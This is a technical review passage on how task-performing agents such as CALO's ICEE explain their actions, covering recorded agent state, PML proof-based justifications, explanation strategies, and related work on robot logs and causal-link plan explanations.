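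Each participant watched four or five of 15 short videos of robots doing chores, such as folding clothes or cooking eggs, and read two of seven reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each video and report, the researchers asked which questions about its behaviour the participant would want the robot to be able to answer, first about the scene and then more broadly. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer each question. They wrote about 19 questions each, compared with an average of between two and three in the CALO interviews, but this does not show that people are more curious about robots, because the researchers had told them to write several questions for every scene.

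The first author sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories without using a scheme fixed in advance. A second person then sorted 100 of them independently, and the two agreed on 79 per cent. That sample drew about equally on all 12 categories, so two people choosing at random would have agreed about one time in 12. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

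(0.79 − 1/12) / (1 − 1/12) ≈ 0.77.

This is respectable, but it also means that about one question in five could have gone elsewhere.

Just over a fifth of the questions asked for details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it had put in a salad. About an eighth asked what the robot could do, and about a ninth asked it to assess its own work. About a tenth began with "why", the kind of question on which most research into explainable robots has concentrated. The researchers put "how did you decide?" and "how did you know?" in separate categories, but together the three categories make up just over a fifth of the questions, about as many as those about details. CALO's users may have meant any of the three by "why did you do that?".

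Questions about details made up 36 per cent of the questions people asked after reading a written summary, but only 16 per cent after watching a video, which had already shown most of the details. An office assistant usually reports in writing on work the user has not watched, so the figure for written summaries is probably the better guide to what CALO's users would need.

Frequency and importance came apart. To compare the ratings fairly, Wachowiak and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for some participants giving higher scores than others, and for some scenes attracting higher scores. Its main parts are

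rating = category + participant + scene + remaining variation.

On this model, questions about potential problems had the highest average, 4.01. They made up only about 6 per cent of the collection, and included what the robot would do if it dropped something and how it made sure its work was correct. "How did you know?" followed closely at about 3.95. "Why" questions averaged 3.58, the second lowest of the 12 categories, just above questions about the robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions.

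The high rating for "how did you know?" supports the CALO team's decision to give provenance its own category. Such questions are about whether the robot's knowledge came from its sensors, its training or something somebody told it. People who had never used CALO and were asking about a robot also cared a good deal about sources.

The low rating for "why" questions is weak evidence against CALO's emphasis on reasons. Participants in the robot study rated only the questions they had written, so the group that scored "why" questions was not the same as the group that scored questions about potential problems. In the CALO interviews, participants all rated the same list. The gap of 0.43 points between the two categories is also smaller than the standard deviation in participants' general level of scoring, which was 0.58. Finally, the robot's actions did not affect the participants, so they had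 a less pressing reason to ask why than someone whose assistant has just sent the wrong order.

Participants' questions also varied with their experience of robots. The 76 who knew least about robots asked about details of what the robot had done in 23 per cent of their questions, compared with 16 per cent for the 24 who knew more. The more experienced group asked relatively more about potential problems. If the same holds for office assistants, SRI's staff may have asked for fewer plain facts than ordinary office workers would have. But most of CALO's test users had two weeks to discover what puzzled them, while participants in the robot study gave their first impressions. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that as people get used to a robot, they may ask less about its abilities and more about its unusual behaviour.

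They also describe the CALO categorisation as less detailed than their own and note that it came without a collection of users' questions. Its most important omission is probably hypothetical questions. One of its seven categories covers what CALO intends to do next, but none is specifically for what it would do if a vendor raised the price or the manager refused to sign. A cautious user would want to ask such questions before delegating a purchase, when the answer can still affect the decision. The later list by Chari and colleagues, which McGuinness co-wrote, includes "what if" questions.

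The same demand applies to planning software. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system whose question types came from an interview with its intended users at a manufacturing company. They wanted to know whether a goal could be met, why it could not be, and what would happen if they insisted on it. The system answers by finding minimal sets of goals that conflict, or minimal sets to give up so that the rest become possible. For a laptop purchase, it might show that the user can get the chosen model by Friday or stay within budget, but not both. To answer such questions, the assistant has to work out what would follow from choices nobody has made yet, as well as keep a log of past actions.

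## Recording what the agent does

ICEE ran outside CALO's task manager. While SPARK, the framework that ran the tasks, collected quotes and arranged meetings, ICEE queried SPARK for its state and stored the results in a separate database. ICEE's explanations of tasks depended on this database, so the team had to decide what information SPARK would expose and in what form ICEE would store it.

### One request through ICEE

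Suppose CALO is buying a laptop and the user clicks on "Why are you getting approval?" In the architecture that McGuinness and colleagues describe, the request goes through these steps:

1. The user interface sends the *explanation dispatcher* a structured request, which names a type of question (motivation) and a task (GetApproval).
2. The dispatcher uses the type to choose an explainer. Questions about tasks go to the *task explainer*.
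3. The task explainer instructs the *wrapper*, a program closely tied to SPARK, to gather information about the task.
4. The wrapper queries SPARK and stores the results in the *task state database*.
5. The *justification generator* reads the database and builds a justification, the formal record of why the agent is doing the task.
6. The task explainer picks out the part of the justification that answers the question.
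7. The dispatcher returns this explanation to the interface, which displays it.

If ICEE already has a justification for the task, it can use that one and skip the middle steps.

The dispatcher also serves two other explainers. One is linked to CALO's store of knowledge and the other to its constraint reasoner, which determines what combinations of requirements are possible. Users can therefore ask all their questions in one place without knowing which part of CALO produced a result. The wrapper is the only part of ICEE that has to deal with SPARK's internal workings.

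### What SPARK had to reveal

The wrapper gets its information through introspective predicates, which are queries that an agent can answer about its own procedures, current state or future steps. Morley and Myers had built introspection into SPARK to allow more sophisticated control of the agent. Explanation required more, so ICEE relied on an expanded set of predicates, which McGuinness and colleagues divide into three kinds. The second query in the table follows one of their examples, and the other two are illustrations.

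| Kind of predicate | What it covers | Example query |
|---|---|---|
| Basic procedure information | Facts that do not depend on when or how a task runs, including how a procedure came to exist | Who wrote GetApproval, or taught it to CALO? |
| Execution information | Facts that arise once a task starts, and the history of completed tasks | Which preconditions did CALO meet before it started GetApproval? |
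| Projection information | Future steps, and the alternatives at decisions already made | What will CALO do once the manager signs, and how else could it have asked for the quotes? |

Basic procedure information is the easiest to collect because it seldom changes, but an assistant that learns can still change its procedures. If CALO starts a purchase on Monday and learns a new approval rule on Tuesday, the current definition of GetApproval may differ from the one the purchase is following. A careful record would link each purchase to the version of the procedure it used.

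Predicting what the agent will do next is harder because SPARK chooses among procedures as it runs, according to the conditions at the time. The laptop purchase has a fixed sequence of three steps, so CALO can list what comes next. A task with five yes-or-no choices ahead of it may continue in as many as 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the answer to "what will you do next?" depends on how those choices turn out.

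Rejected alternatives and future steps belong in the same category because both are courses of action the agent has not taken. The agent can work out future steps from its procedures and present state when the user asks. But it has to save its reason for choosing one action over another when it makes the choice, because the conditions behind the choice may change later. Suppose that CALO emailed a vendor on Monday because the vendor's website was down. If the site is working again by Thursday, a program that reran the choice then would find no reason for the email.

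### Taking a snapshot

The wrapper collects a snapshot of SPARK's current state and the earlier decisions that led to it. It works recursively, applying the same kinds of query to each result. For the laptop, it first retrieves the agent's current intentions, one of which is to get approval. It then looks up the procedure instance that led to that intention. A procedure instance is a single run of a procedure, in this case this laptop purchase. Next, the wrapper looks up the procedure that the run follows, the preconditions CALO met before starting it, and the intention that led to it. It continues until it reaches the user's original request.

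This method works however many layers a task has, and it lets the wrapper ignore the hundreds of facts in SPARK that are unrelated to current work. But because the search starts from current intentions, it will not reach a meeting that CALO finished arranging last month. To answer a question about that meeting, ICEE would need to query the history of completed tasks directly.

The wrapper stores the snapshot in a schema (a fixed layout of record types and their relations) that does not depend on SPARK. McGuinness and colleagues justify this by arguing that most systems for carrying out tasks have the same basic structure. They mainly compare SPARK with blackboard systems, in which separate modules monitor a shared store of data and contribute when they can. These modules, called knowledge sources, correspond to SPARK's procedures, and "knowledge source activation records" correspond to its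 procedure instances. The schema uses SPARK's names, but a wrapper for a blackboard system could fill in the same records.

A common schema saves work when there are several frameworks to explain. With three frameworks and seven categories of question, a team without a schema might have to write 3 × 7 = 21 pieces of software, one for each pairing. With a schema, it needs three wrappers and seven sets of explanation strategies, or ten pieces. SPARK alone needs eight pieces with the schema and seven without it, so the schema saved work only if somebody used ICEE with a second framework.

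The team wanted the wrapper and schema to meet three criteria, each of which excludes something a programmer might be tempted to do:

| Criterion | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The wrapper gathers information likely to meet some need of the user | Copying all of SPARK's internal bookkeeping |
| Reusability | The information is also useful to other components that reason about actions | Storing only finished English sentences |
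| Generality | The schema suits other kinds of agent | Record types that make sense only inside SPARK |

The reusability criterion reflects CALO's needs beyond explanation. For example, a component that learns procedures can use a record that a certain condition has not yet been met, but it can do little with the sentence "I am waiting for a signature". McGuinness and colleagues also suggest using the schema to archive the agent's past states.

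The criteria can conflict. A peculiarity of SPARK's scheduling might be salient because it is the real reason for a delay, yet not belong in a general schema. Choosing salient information also depends on guessing users' questions correctly. A team that recorded only enough to answer the CALO users' four favourite questions might have left out the steps an agent takes after a failure. Those steps matter for the questions that people rated highest in the household robot study, which were about potential problems.

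### The laptop purchase as a set of records

Suppose that on Thursday morning CALO has all three quotes for the laptop but no signature on the approval form. The table below reconstructs what the database would hold. The record types follow McGuinness and colleagues' description of the schema, but the names, dates and prices are invented.

| Record type | Entry | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | BuyLaptop | Steps: GetQuotes, GetApproval, SendOrderToPurchasing. Author: an SRI engineer |
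| Procedure | GetApproval | Starts when CALO has three quotes from three sources. Ends when the approver has signed the form |
| Intention | Buy a laptop | Source: the user's request on Monday at 9.10. Current |
| Procedure instance | BuyLaptop-1 | A run of BuyLaptop. Specification: 14-inch screen, 2 GB of memory |
| Procedure instance | GetQuotes-1 | A run of GetQuotes, within BuyLaptop-1. Quotes: vendor A $1,450, vendor B $1,520, vendor C $1,610. Finished Wednesday at 15.40 |
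| Termination condition | GetQuotes-1: three quotes from three sources | Satisfied |
| Intention | Get approval | Source: BuyLaptop-1. Current |
| Procedure instance | GetApproval-1 | A run of GetApproval, within BuyLaptop-1. Approver: the department manager. Started Wednesday at 15.41 |
| Precondition | GetApproval-1: three quotes from three sources | Met |
| Termination condition | GetApproval-1: form signed | Not satisfied |

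The records are linked, so a program can start from the unsigned form, find that it belongs to GetApproval-1, and follow the links through BuyLaptop-1 to Monday's request. ICEE uses these records in its justifications to show how a task serves the user's goal, why it could start and why it has not ended.

SendOrderToPurchasing has no procedure instance because CALO has not started that step. The step appears only in the definition of BuyLaptop, so ICEE would need a projection predicate to report when the order will be sent.

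The entries also record what CALO has concluded, so an accurate record of the agent's state can contain false statements about the office. If vendors B and C are two trading names of one company, CALO has quotes from only two sources, but the database will still contain "satisfied". Similarly, the manager may have signed a paper copy of the form that nobody has scanned.

### How recording goes wrong

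The most basic failure is that the agent never exposes the relevant state. In *Explanation of adaptive systems*, a doctoral thesis on ICEE, Glass (2011) particularly emphasizes the information a system must provide to be "explainable". The laptop records show that CALO has not received a signed form, but not whether the manager has opened the email. If the email component never exposes the fact that the message bounced, ICEE can only report that CALO is waiting for a signature. This is true, but it would lead the user to chase the manager when the address is wrong.

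An incomplete record can be worse than an empty one, which produces no answer. In the bounced email case, the user gets a fluent explanation with no sign that anything is missing. If the database distinguished "no" from "unknown", ICEE could report that CALO had sent the form but could not confirm its arrival. Adding a predicate later would help with future purchases, but it could not recover a state that the agent had already discarded.

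A snapshot can also go stale. If ICEE builds a justification at 11.00 and the manager signs at 11.02, a user who asks at 11.05 may hear that the form is still unsigned. The risk depends on how quickly the task changes. If changes happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that a snapshot *t* hours old has missed at least one is

1 − e^(−λ*t*).

If a laptop purchase changes once per eight-hour working day, a five-minute-old snapshot of it has about a 1 per cent chance of being out of date. If a negotiation over meeting times changes every minute on average, the chance is over 99 per cent. Reusing a justification is therefore reasonable only for tasks that change slowly, and ICEE should check for changes first.

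Even a fresh snapshot can be inconsistent, because the wrapper makes its queries one after another. If it reads the form's status just before the manager signs and the list of running tasks just after, the database will record an unsigned form and an order already on its way to purchasing, a combination that never existed. To prevent this, SPARK would have to pause during the queries, or the wrapper would have to detect the change and start again.

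The third difficulty is the wrapper. According to McGuinness and colleagues, explaining a new framework requires only a new wrapper, with no change to the justifications or explanation strategies. This may understate the work, since the new framework must also be able to answer the wrapper's queries. A conventional program that does not keep its goals in identifiable structures would need rebuilding first. The wrapper is also closely tied to SPARK, so a change to SPARK's internals could break it.

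In 2007, the case for reuse rested mostly on an argument from similarity, supported by early work on a second system, GILA (the Generalized Integrated Learning Architecture). GILA was another DARPA project, in which several learning programs worked together on problems such as conflicting claims to airspace. *Towards the Explanation of Workflows* describes an explainer for GILA that converted workflow logs into a version of the Proof Markup Language (PML), the format ICEE used to store justifications, and displayed the steps as a graph. This is good evidence that the format could serve a very different system, but weaker evidence for ICEE's way of collecting information, because the GILA explainer worked from logs and ICEE's wrapper queried a running agent.

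### A robot that logs every change

A continuous log avoids some of the problems with snapshots. *Becoming Action-aware through Reasoning about Logged Plan Execution Traces* (Mösenlechner, Demmel and Beetz, 2010) describes such a log for a household robot at the Technical University of Munich. The robot's control system, CRAM (the Cognitive Robotic Abstract Machine), keeps the relevant state, including the robot's estimated position and the status of each task, in special variables. Whenever a variable changes, CRAM saves the new value with a timestamp. To find the robot's state at any past moment, a program looks up the last value of each variable before that time.

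The log did not noticeably slow the robot down, and complex queries about fast-changing data, such as its position, took less than five seconds. The researchers give example queries and these general observations on speed, but no detailed measurements or user tests. Still, the result suggests that CALO could have kept a similar log without storage or speed problems, since a laptop purchase might change state only 20 times in a week, while a moving robot might do so many times a minute. Covering the whole system would have been harder, because CALO combined software from many organisations, whereas CRAM's designers could rely on one type of variable throughout.

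A log of changes does not contain the reasons for them, so CRAM's programmers have to label each part of a plan with its purpose. For example, they might label one routine "achieve: cup on table" and a routine inside it "achieve: cup in hand". If someone asks why the robot picked up the cup, the system finds the enclosing routine and answers that the robot was putting the cup on the table. CALO's stack of intentions serves the same function. In both systems, a poor description of the goal, whether somebody wrote it or the agent learned it, produces a poor explanation.

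Mösenlechner and colleagues do not treat the label as proof that the robot succeeded. They work out from logged events, such as the gripper closing on an object, whether the intended state came about. This lets CRAM detect a mistake in which no individual step fails. Suppose that the robot has to put one cup on the table and another on the counter, but it puts a cup on the table and then moves the same cup to the counter. Both tasks end successfully. CRAM finds the error by looking for a goal *o* that meets this condition:

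*o* was the goal of a direct subtask of the main task, and *o* does not hold when the main task ends.

The first cup is no longer on the table at the end, so the condition is met. An office assistant could make a similar mistake by reserving a room for one meeting and then reassigning it to another. Each booking would succeed, and a snapshot of the assistant's current intentions taken afterwards might not show the conflict.

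CRAM's log has no equivalent of ICEE's projection predicates. The basic queries that Mösenlechner and colleagues list cover the robot's goals, beliefs, actions and failures, but not the options it rejected or the steps it has yet to take. If the robot fetches a cup from the cupboard when there was a clean one in the dishwasher, the log can show that it believed the first cup was in the cupboard, but not whether it considered the dishwasher, unless a programmer has made the plan store that comparison in a variable.

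## Turning records into reasons and answers

ICEE's database holds facts about the laptop purchase, such as which quotes CALO has received and which form lacks a signature. To answer "Why are you getting approval?", ICEE has to pick out the facts that make up a reason and put them into words. It first builds a justification, then applies an explanation strategy, a rule for choosing which part of the justification answers the question.

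### The parts of a justification

McGuinness and colleagues divide the justification for doing a task *T* into three parts:

- *Relevance*: doing *T* helps the agent to achieve a larger goal, and the user is aware of that goal and accepts it.
- *Applicability*: the conditions for starting *T* held when the agent started it.
- *Termination*: at least one condition for ending *T* does not yet hold.

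Each part addresses a different doubt. A user who asks why CALO is getting approval may not see what a signature has to do with buying a laptop. Another may know that the company requires a signature but suspect that CALO has gone to the manager too early. A third may accept both the purpose and the timing but wonder why CALO is still working on the approval two days later. Telling this third user that approval is a step in buying a laptop would be accurate but would not explain the delay.

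Each part can also fail on its own. If the user cancelled the purchase on Tuesday and CALO missed the message, the approval is no longer relevant, even though the quotes are in and the form is unsigned. If CALO approached the manager after only two quotes, the task was relevant and unfinished, but CALO should not have started it. If the manager has signed and CALO keeps sending reminders, only the termination part fails.

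Applicability differs from the other two because it concerns a past moment. Suppose vendor C withdraws its quote on Thursday. CALO had three quotes when it started GetApproval on Wednesday, so the applicability part still holds, and ICEE can truthfully report that the starting condition was met. But the user now has only two usable quotes and would want to know that. An answer about starting conditions should therefore include the time they held.

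Earlier explanation systems left out termination and, according to McGuinness and colleagues, generally did not separate relevance from applicability. They had less need for this distinction because they explained conclusions, which, unlike actions, do not have to be timed.

The three parts do not fully explain why the agent is doing *T* rather than something else. Suppose CALO can request quotes by email or through vendors' websites, and either method would serve the purchase and could be started now. A justification for emailing the vendors would be complete without any reason for preferring email. McGuinness and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that applicability may include the conditions that led the agent to prefer *T* to the alternatives. If the agent does not expose those conditions, the justification shows that emailing was reasonable, but not that it was better than using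 the websites.

### Writing the justification as a proof

ICEE stores justifications in the Proof Markup Language (PML). Pinheiro da Silva, McGuinness and Fikes designed PML, which they describe in *A Proof Markup Language for Semantic Web Services*, for a web on which programs would use answers from unfamiliar programs and need a way to check them. It is part of Inference Web, a set of Stanford tools for storing, browsing and simplifying justifications. CALO had a similar problem within a single system, since its many components needed a common format for sharing justifications. ICEE was the first to use PML to explain how a program carries out tasks.

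The basic unit of PML is the node set, which represents one step in a proof. It has a conclusion and any number of inference steps, each giving one way to justify that conclusion. An inference step names the rule that produced the conclusion and lists its antecedents, which are the node sets whose conclusions served as premises. It also records which program applied the rule and when. If a conclusion came directly from a source, such as a person or a document, the inference step uses a rule called DirectAssertion and must name at least one source. Steps that use other rules name no source, because their support comes from their antecedents.

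Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a program that recommends wine. The conclusion of one node set is that a dish called Tony's Specialty is seafood. Its two antecedents are that crab is a kind of seafood and that if crab is a kind of *x*, then Tony's Specialty is too. The inference step records that *x* stands for seafood. A user who wonders why the program suggested white wine can follow the antecedents back to the fact that the dish contains crab.

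In a justification for a task *T*, the final conclusion is a sentence in formal logic stating that the agent is currently executing *T*. It has three antecedents, one each for relevance, applicability and termination, and ICEE supports each with information from SPARK's introspective predicates. The table below shows the justification for the laptop purchase on Thursday morning, when CALO has all three quotes but no signature. The numbering and the names of the first four rules are illustrative.

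| Node set | Conclusion | Rule | Antecedents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CALO is executing GetApproval | Task justification | 2, 3, 4 | |
| 2 | GetApproval furthers a goal the user accepts | Relevance | 5, 6 | |
| 3 | The conditions for starting GetApproval held on Wednesday at 15.41 | Applicability | 7, 8 | |
| 4 | A condition for ending GetApproval does not hold | Termination | 9, 10 | |
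| 5 | GetApproval is a step in buying the laptop | DirectAssertion | | The BuyLaptop procedure |
| 6 | The user wants CALO to buy a laptop | DirectAssertion | | The user's request on Monday |
| 7 | GetApproval may start once CALO has three quotes from three sources | DirectAssertion | | The GetApproval procedure |
| 8 | CALO had three quotes from three sources on Wednesday at 15.41 | DirectAssertion | | SPARK's record of GetQuotes |
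| 9 | GetApproval ends when the approver has signed the form | DirectAssertion | | The GetApproval procedure |
| 10 | CALO has no signed form | DirectAssertion | | SPARK's current state |

The conclusion of node set 3 includes the time because PML's own timestamp records only when a program produced the inference step. If ICEE builds the justification on Thursday, even the steps about Wednesday will carry Thursday's date.

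In a fuller version, node set 8 would have its own antecedents, one for each vendor's quote. The proof would then extend back to the vendors, and a user could ask where a particular price came from.

Since a node set can have several inference steps, one PML document can contain several proofs of the same conclusion. Suppose the department also needs the signed form for a budget review that the user has delegated to CALO. GetApproval now furthers two accepted goals, so node set 2 has two inference steps. If GetApproval also requires CALO to file a copy of the form, there are two unmet conditions for ending it, and node set 4 has two inference steps as well. As long as no node set appears twice in a proof, the number of proofs of a node set *N* is

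proofs(*N*) = the sum, over the inference steps of *N*, of the product of proofs(*A*) over the step's antecedents *A*.

A direct assertion has no antecedents and counts as one proof. Node set 1 therefore has 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 proofs. Each is a complete reason for getting approval, so the user needs only one, and ICEE has to choose which goal and which unmet condition to mention.

### When only two quotes have arrived

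Now suppose the user asks the same question at noon on Wednesday, when vendors A and B have replied but vendor C has not. The conclusion in node set 8 would be that CALO has three quotes, but nothing in the records supports this, so the node set has no inference step. In PML, a node set without an inference step marks a goal that the program has not yet proved. Under the formula, node set 8 has zero proofs, and multiplying by that zero means node sets 3 and 1 have zero proofs too.

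This result is correct because CALO is not executing GetApproval. The user's question wrongly assumes that it is, and a good answer would correct this: "I am not getting approval yet. I have two quotes and need a third." The incomplete proof contains the information for this answer, because the unproved node set is the condition holding up the approval. However, ICEE's task justifications always explain why the agent is executing a task. To explain why it is not executing one, ICEE would need an extra strategy that looked for the missing support.

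ICEE's interface makes such questions less likely. It displays the tasks that CALO is currently executing, so on Wednesday at noon it would list GetQuotes. The justification for GetQuotes is complete:

| Part | Why CALO is still getting quotes |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Getting quotes is a step in buying the laptop the user asked for |
| Applicability | CALO had a specification for the laptop when it started |
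| Termination | CALO has quotes from only two of the three sources it needs |

GetQuotes has not ended and GetApproval has not begun because vendor C has not replied with a quote. This is the useful part of the answer whichever task the user asks about.

Failed tasks are harder to explain. If GetQuotes fails because vendor C has gone out of business, CALO is no longer executing it, so there is no current activity to justify, but the user will still want to know what went wrong. In 2007, McGuinness and colleagues listed explaining failures and conflicts among the work still in progress.

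### Choosing the answer

A ten-part proof is too long an answer to a short question, and real proofs can be much longer. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues mention proofs with hundreds or thousands of node sets, and observe that a few key ones are often enough for most users. They consider any transformation of a proof an explanation if the user finds the result easier to understand. For example, Inference Web's browser has a "lens" that displays only the node sets within a chosen number of inference steps of a conclusion. A lens set to one step would show the conclusion and its three antecedents, which are four of the ten node sets in the laptop proof. An explanation can also list only the direct assertions the reasoning started from, or replace several small steps with a single larger one.

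ICEE answers requests with explanation strategies, each of which retrieves information from the justification, selects what is relevant to the request and presents it to the user. When a user asks "Why are you getting approval?", ICEE looks up the strategies for motivation questions and chooses one. Having several strategies is useful because users can ask the same question with different doubts in mind.

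The main strategies would produce answers like these from the Thursday records:

| Strategy | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Reveal the task hierarchy | "Getting approval is one step in buying your laptop." |
| Describe the task more abstractly | "I am getting your purchase authorised." |
| Expose a starting condition | "I had quotes from three vendors, so I could ask for approval." |
| Expose an ending condition | "I am waiting for the department manager to sign the form." |
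| Reveal a dependency between tasks | "I need a signed form before I can send the order to purchasing." |
| Give a source | "The requirement for approval comes from the BuyLaptop procedure." |

ICEE can produce the first answer by filling in a template. It takes the current task from node set 1 and the larger task from node set 5, and puts a readable name for each into a fixed sentence. This requires no general ability to write English, and it leaves little room for the wording to depart from the record. But each new kind of answer needs its own template.

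In principle, ICEE chooses among strategies based on the state of the system, past interactions and a model of the user. For example, it would be pointless to repeat the first answer if the user has just received it and asks again. But the user model contained only preferences, so it had no record of what the user knew about laptops, purchasing rules or CALO itself. The team was looking into ways to learn more from users' interactions.

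This leaves a gap in the method, because the definition of relevance requires a goal that the user *already knows about and accepts*. The laptop example meets this requirement easily, since the user requested the purchase. But suppose that CALO is emailing the department manager to get a signature for the laptop, which it is buying as part of setting up an office for a new colleague. The explanation can stop at the laptop for someone who knows about the purchase, but it has to continue to the office setup for someone who knows only about the new colleague. A program with no record of what its users know has to guess where to stop.

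Follow-up questions let the user correct a bad guess. After explaining that approval is a step in the purchase, ICEE might suggest these:

- Why are you buying a laptop?
- Why haven't you finished getting approval yet?
- Why is getting approval a subgoal of buying a laptop?
- When will you finish getting approval?
- What sources did you use to get approval?

The first question moves one level up the hierarchy, and the user can repeat it until they reach a goal they recognise. The second leads to the termination part of the justification. The fourth needs information that isn't in the proof, such as an estimate of how long managers usually take to sign. Letting the user choose a question partly makes up for the limits of the user model, but it takes an extra click or two.

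The third question is the hardest. ICEE's records show that BuyLaptop includes GetApproval, but not necessarily why whoever wrote BuyLaptop included it. If the reason is a company rule that nobody entered into the system, ICEE can only reply that the procedure requires approval. Swartout had run into the same problem with the digitalis program, which could report its rule about calcium but not the medical reason for it.

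### Other ways to explain an action

ICEE explains an action by collecting the conditions associated with it. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994), by contrast, describes an agent that finds out by experiment which conditions made a difference. The agent recalls the situation in which it made a decision, then replays the decision with facts changed to see whether the decision changes too. The replays can also show what the agent would have done instead.

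Suppose CALO chose vendor A, which was the cheapest, the fastest to deliver and the user's usual supplier. A list of satisfied conditions would include all three facts. If slower delivery would not have changed the choice but a higher price would have, Johnson's method would identify the price as the reason. It would therefore address why the agent preferred one option to another, a question the three-part justification can leave open. It could also answer some of the "what if" questions that people wanted to ask household robots.

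The main difficulty is choosing which facts to change. With ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 altered situations. Changing one fact at a time takes only ten replays, but it can miss a reason when another reason leads to the same decision. For example, a company might require approval for any purchase over $1,000 and for any purchase by a contractor. If a contractor wants a $1,450 laptop, lowering the price alone does not remove the need for approval, and neither does making the buyer a permanent employee. These replays would suggest that neither fact matters, although each is sufficient on its own. An assistant that learns would also have to keep old versions of its procedures, since replaying last month's decision with this month's procedure could give a different result.

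McGuinness and colleagues consider Johnson's method somewhat similar to how they treat the conditions that control when a task can start, but object that his method does not cover relevance or termination. They describe the difference fairly, though the two methods could work together. A program could use the three-part justification for most questions and replay a decision only when the user asked why CALO had chosen one vendor over another.

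McGuinness and colleagues also discuss an explanation module that Schulman and Hayes-Roth built in 1988 for BB1, a blackboard system. BB1 kept an explicit control plan, a record of its strategy for deciding what to do next, and the module explained each action by its place in that plan. CALO had no such plan, so its reasons had to come from its procedures and intentions. McGuinness and colleagues argue that most other intelligent systems also lack an explicit control plan.

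Later work on BDI agents has stayed closer to ICEE. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues use a log of events to explain the behaviour of agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. These events include forming an intention, selecting a plan and carrying out an action. To explain an action, their program works backwards through the log. The first answer might be that the action's preconditions held and that the agent had selected a plan containing it. The user can then ask why the agent selected that plan. A dictionary written for each application translates the program's formal terms into ordinary language.

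A Gwendolen plan has a triggering event, a guard (a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan) and a list of things to do. The event often provides something like relevance, and the guard provides applicability. Gwendolen also checks whether a goal already holds before adding it to the agent's current work, which resembles the termination test. Much of the same information is therefore available, even though Koeman and colleagues developed their explanations from research on debugging.

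Their log also covers choices between plans, but a true answer about such a choice may be disappointing. If several Gwendolen plans are applicable, the agent by default takes whichever comes first in the program. A user who asks why the robot went through the kitchen may learn that the kitchen plan came before the hallway plan in the file. The programmer may have had a good reason for putting it first, but the log does not contain that reason. Similarly, an agent with several intentions works through them in a queue by default, so it may have turned to the laptop only because that intention was next in the queue. Koeman and colleagues report that Winikoff and others tried to supply better reasons by adding the agent's preferences to its explanations, which would allow an answer such as "I chose the kitchen because it was quicker".

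### Causal links and the empty fridge

Another family of methods explains the steps of a plan by the *causal links* between them. An action has a causal link to a later one if it brings about a fact that the later one needs and nothing in between undoes that fact. In the laptop purchase, GetQuotes has a causal link to GetApproval because it supplies the three quotes.

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turn these links into proofs. In their system, a step is necessary if any of the following is true:

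1. It achieves one of the goals.
2. It supplies a precondition of another necessary step.
3. It belongs to the original task.
4. It is part of carrying out a larger necessary step.

The example is a plan for emailing a photograph from a phone. To explain why the user must open the photo album, the system proves that opening it makes it possible to select a picture, that selecting a picture is necessary for pressing the "send by email" button, that pressing the button is part of sending the picture, and that sending the picture is the original task. ICEE's task hierarchy corresponds to the last two reasons, and causal links add the first two. A prototype found such proofs within a few seconds.

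Proofs of this kind can be correct and still produce odd explanations. In *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, Lindner and Olz imagine a robot that has to serve a can of coke from a fridge that holds only one can, and make sure that there is coke in the fridge afterwards. The robot serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Since the fridge must be empty before the robot can refill it, there is a causal link from serving to refilling. Several explanation methods treat causal links as purposes, which gives the explanation that the robot served the coke *in order to* refill the fridge.

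A causal link does not distinguish a fact that makes a later action possible from one that makes it necessary. Some causes also have no causal link. Suppose a robot apologises because it passed too close to someone. It can apologise at any time, so passing too close is not a precondition of the apology, and a method that relies on causal links cannot connect the two.

Lindner and Olz propose a counterfactual test. Suppose that a fact *e* holds just before action *A*. Then *e* *demands* *A* if the following is true:

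had *e* been false at that moment, the agent could have reached its goal by doing only some or all of the actions after *A*, without *A* itself.

If the fridge had still contained coke after the robot served a can, the robot would have had nothing left to do. So the robot needs to refill the fridge because it is empty. In the same way, the robot needs to apologize because it came too close, even though coming too close is not a precondition for apologizing.

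ICEE's three-part justification does not distinguish conditions that make a task necessary from those that only make it possible. Suppose that the company requires approval only for purchases over $1,000, and that GetApproval has two starting conditions, a price above $1,000 and three quotes. The price makes approval necessary, because CALO could have bought a cheaper laptop without it. The quotes only make it possible to ask for approval. ICEE's applicability part would treat both as conditions that held when the task started, even though the price is the better answer for a user who wonders why a laptop needs approval at all.

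ICEE's simplest strategy avoids a related mistake. Lindner and Olz show that skipping the middle of a chain of causal links can produce nonsense. In their example, a robot serves a coke, which leads to refilling the fridge, which leads to coke being in the fridge. Without the middle step, the explanation becomes that the robot served the coke to keep coke in the fridge. Skipping levels of a task hierarchy is safer. If filling in a form is part of getting approval, and getting approval is part of buying a laptop, then filling in the form is part of buying a laptop. ICEE can therefore shorten an answer about the hierarchy without making it false, although an answer that skips too many levels may be too vague to help.

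### Faithful accounts of bad procedures

Explanations should at least match what the program did. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, call for explanations that draw on the same knowledge the program used. ICEE largely follows this principle because its justifications come from SPARK's procedures and execution state.

But a faithful explanation can describe a bad procedure. Suppose that company policy requires two signatures for an expensive laptop, and CALO has learned from an ambiguous instruction that one is enough. The manager signs, and CALO starts sending the order to purchasing. A user who asks why could get a justification in which every statement is true:

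- Sending the order is a step in buying the laptop the user asked for.
- The procedure requires one signature before this step, and CALO had one.
- The purchasing department has not yet received the order.

The proof is sound in form, but CALO is breaking company policy. PML's checks would not catch the error because they cover only the proof's form. They require, for example, that each step has the right number of premises for its rule and that each direct assertion names a source, so a false assertion with a named source would pass.

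Seegebarth and colleagues state that their explanations are correct *with respect to the planning system*. They argue that users can therefore feel certain about the explanations, and that this helps establish trust in the planner. That certainty is reasonable if it means that the planner did include a step for the stated reason. But the step may still be a bad idea, because the planner may have started from a wrong description of the phone, the office or the user's wishes. Users who treat a valid explanation as evidence that the plan is good will trust some plans they ought to question.

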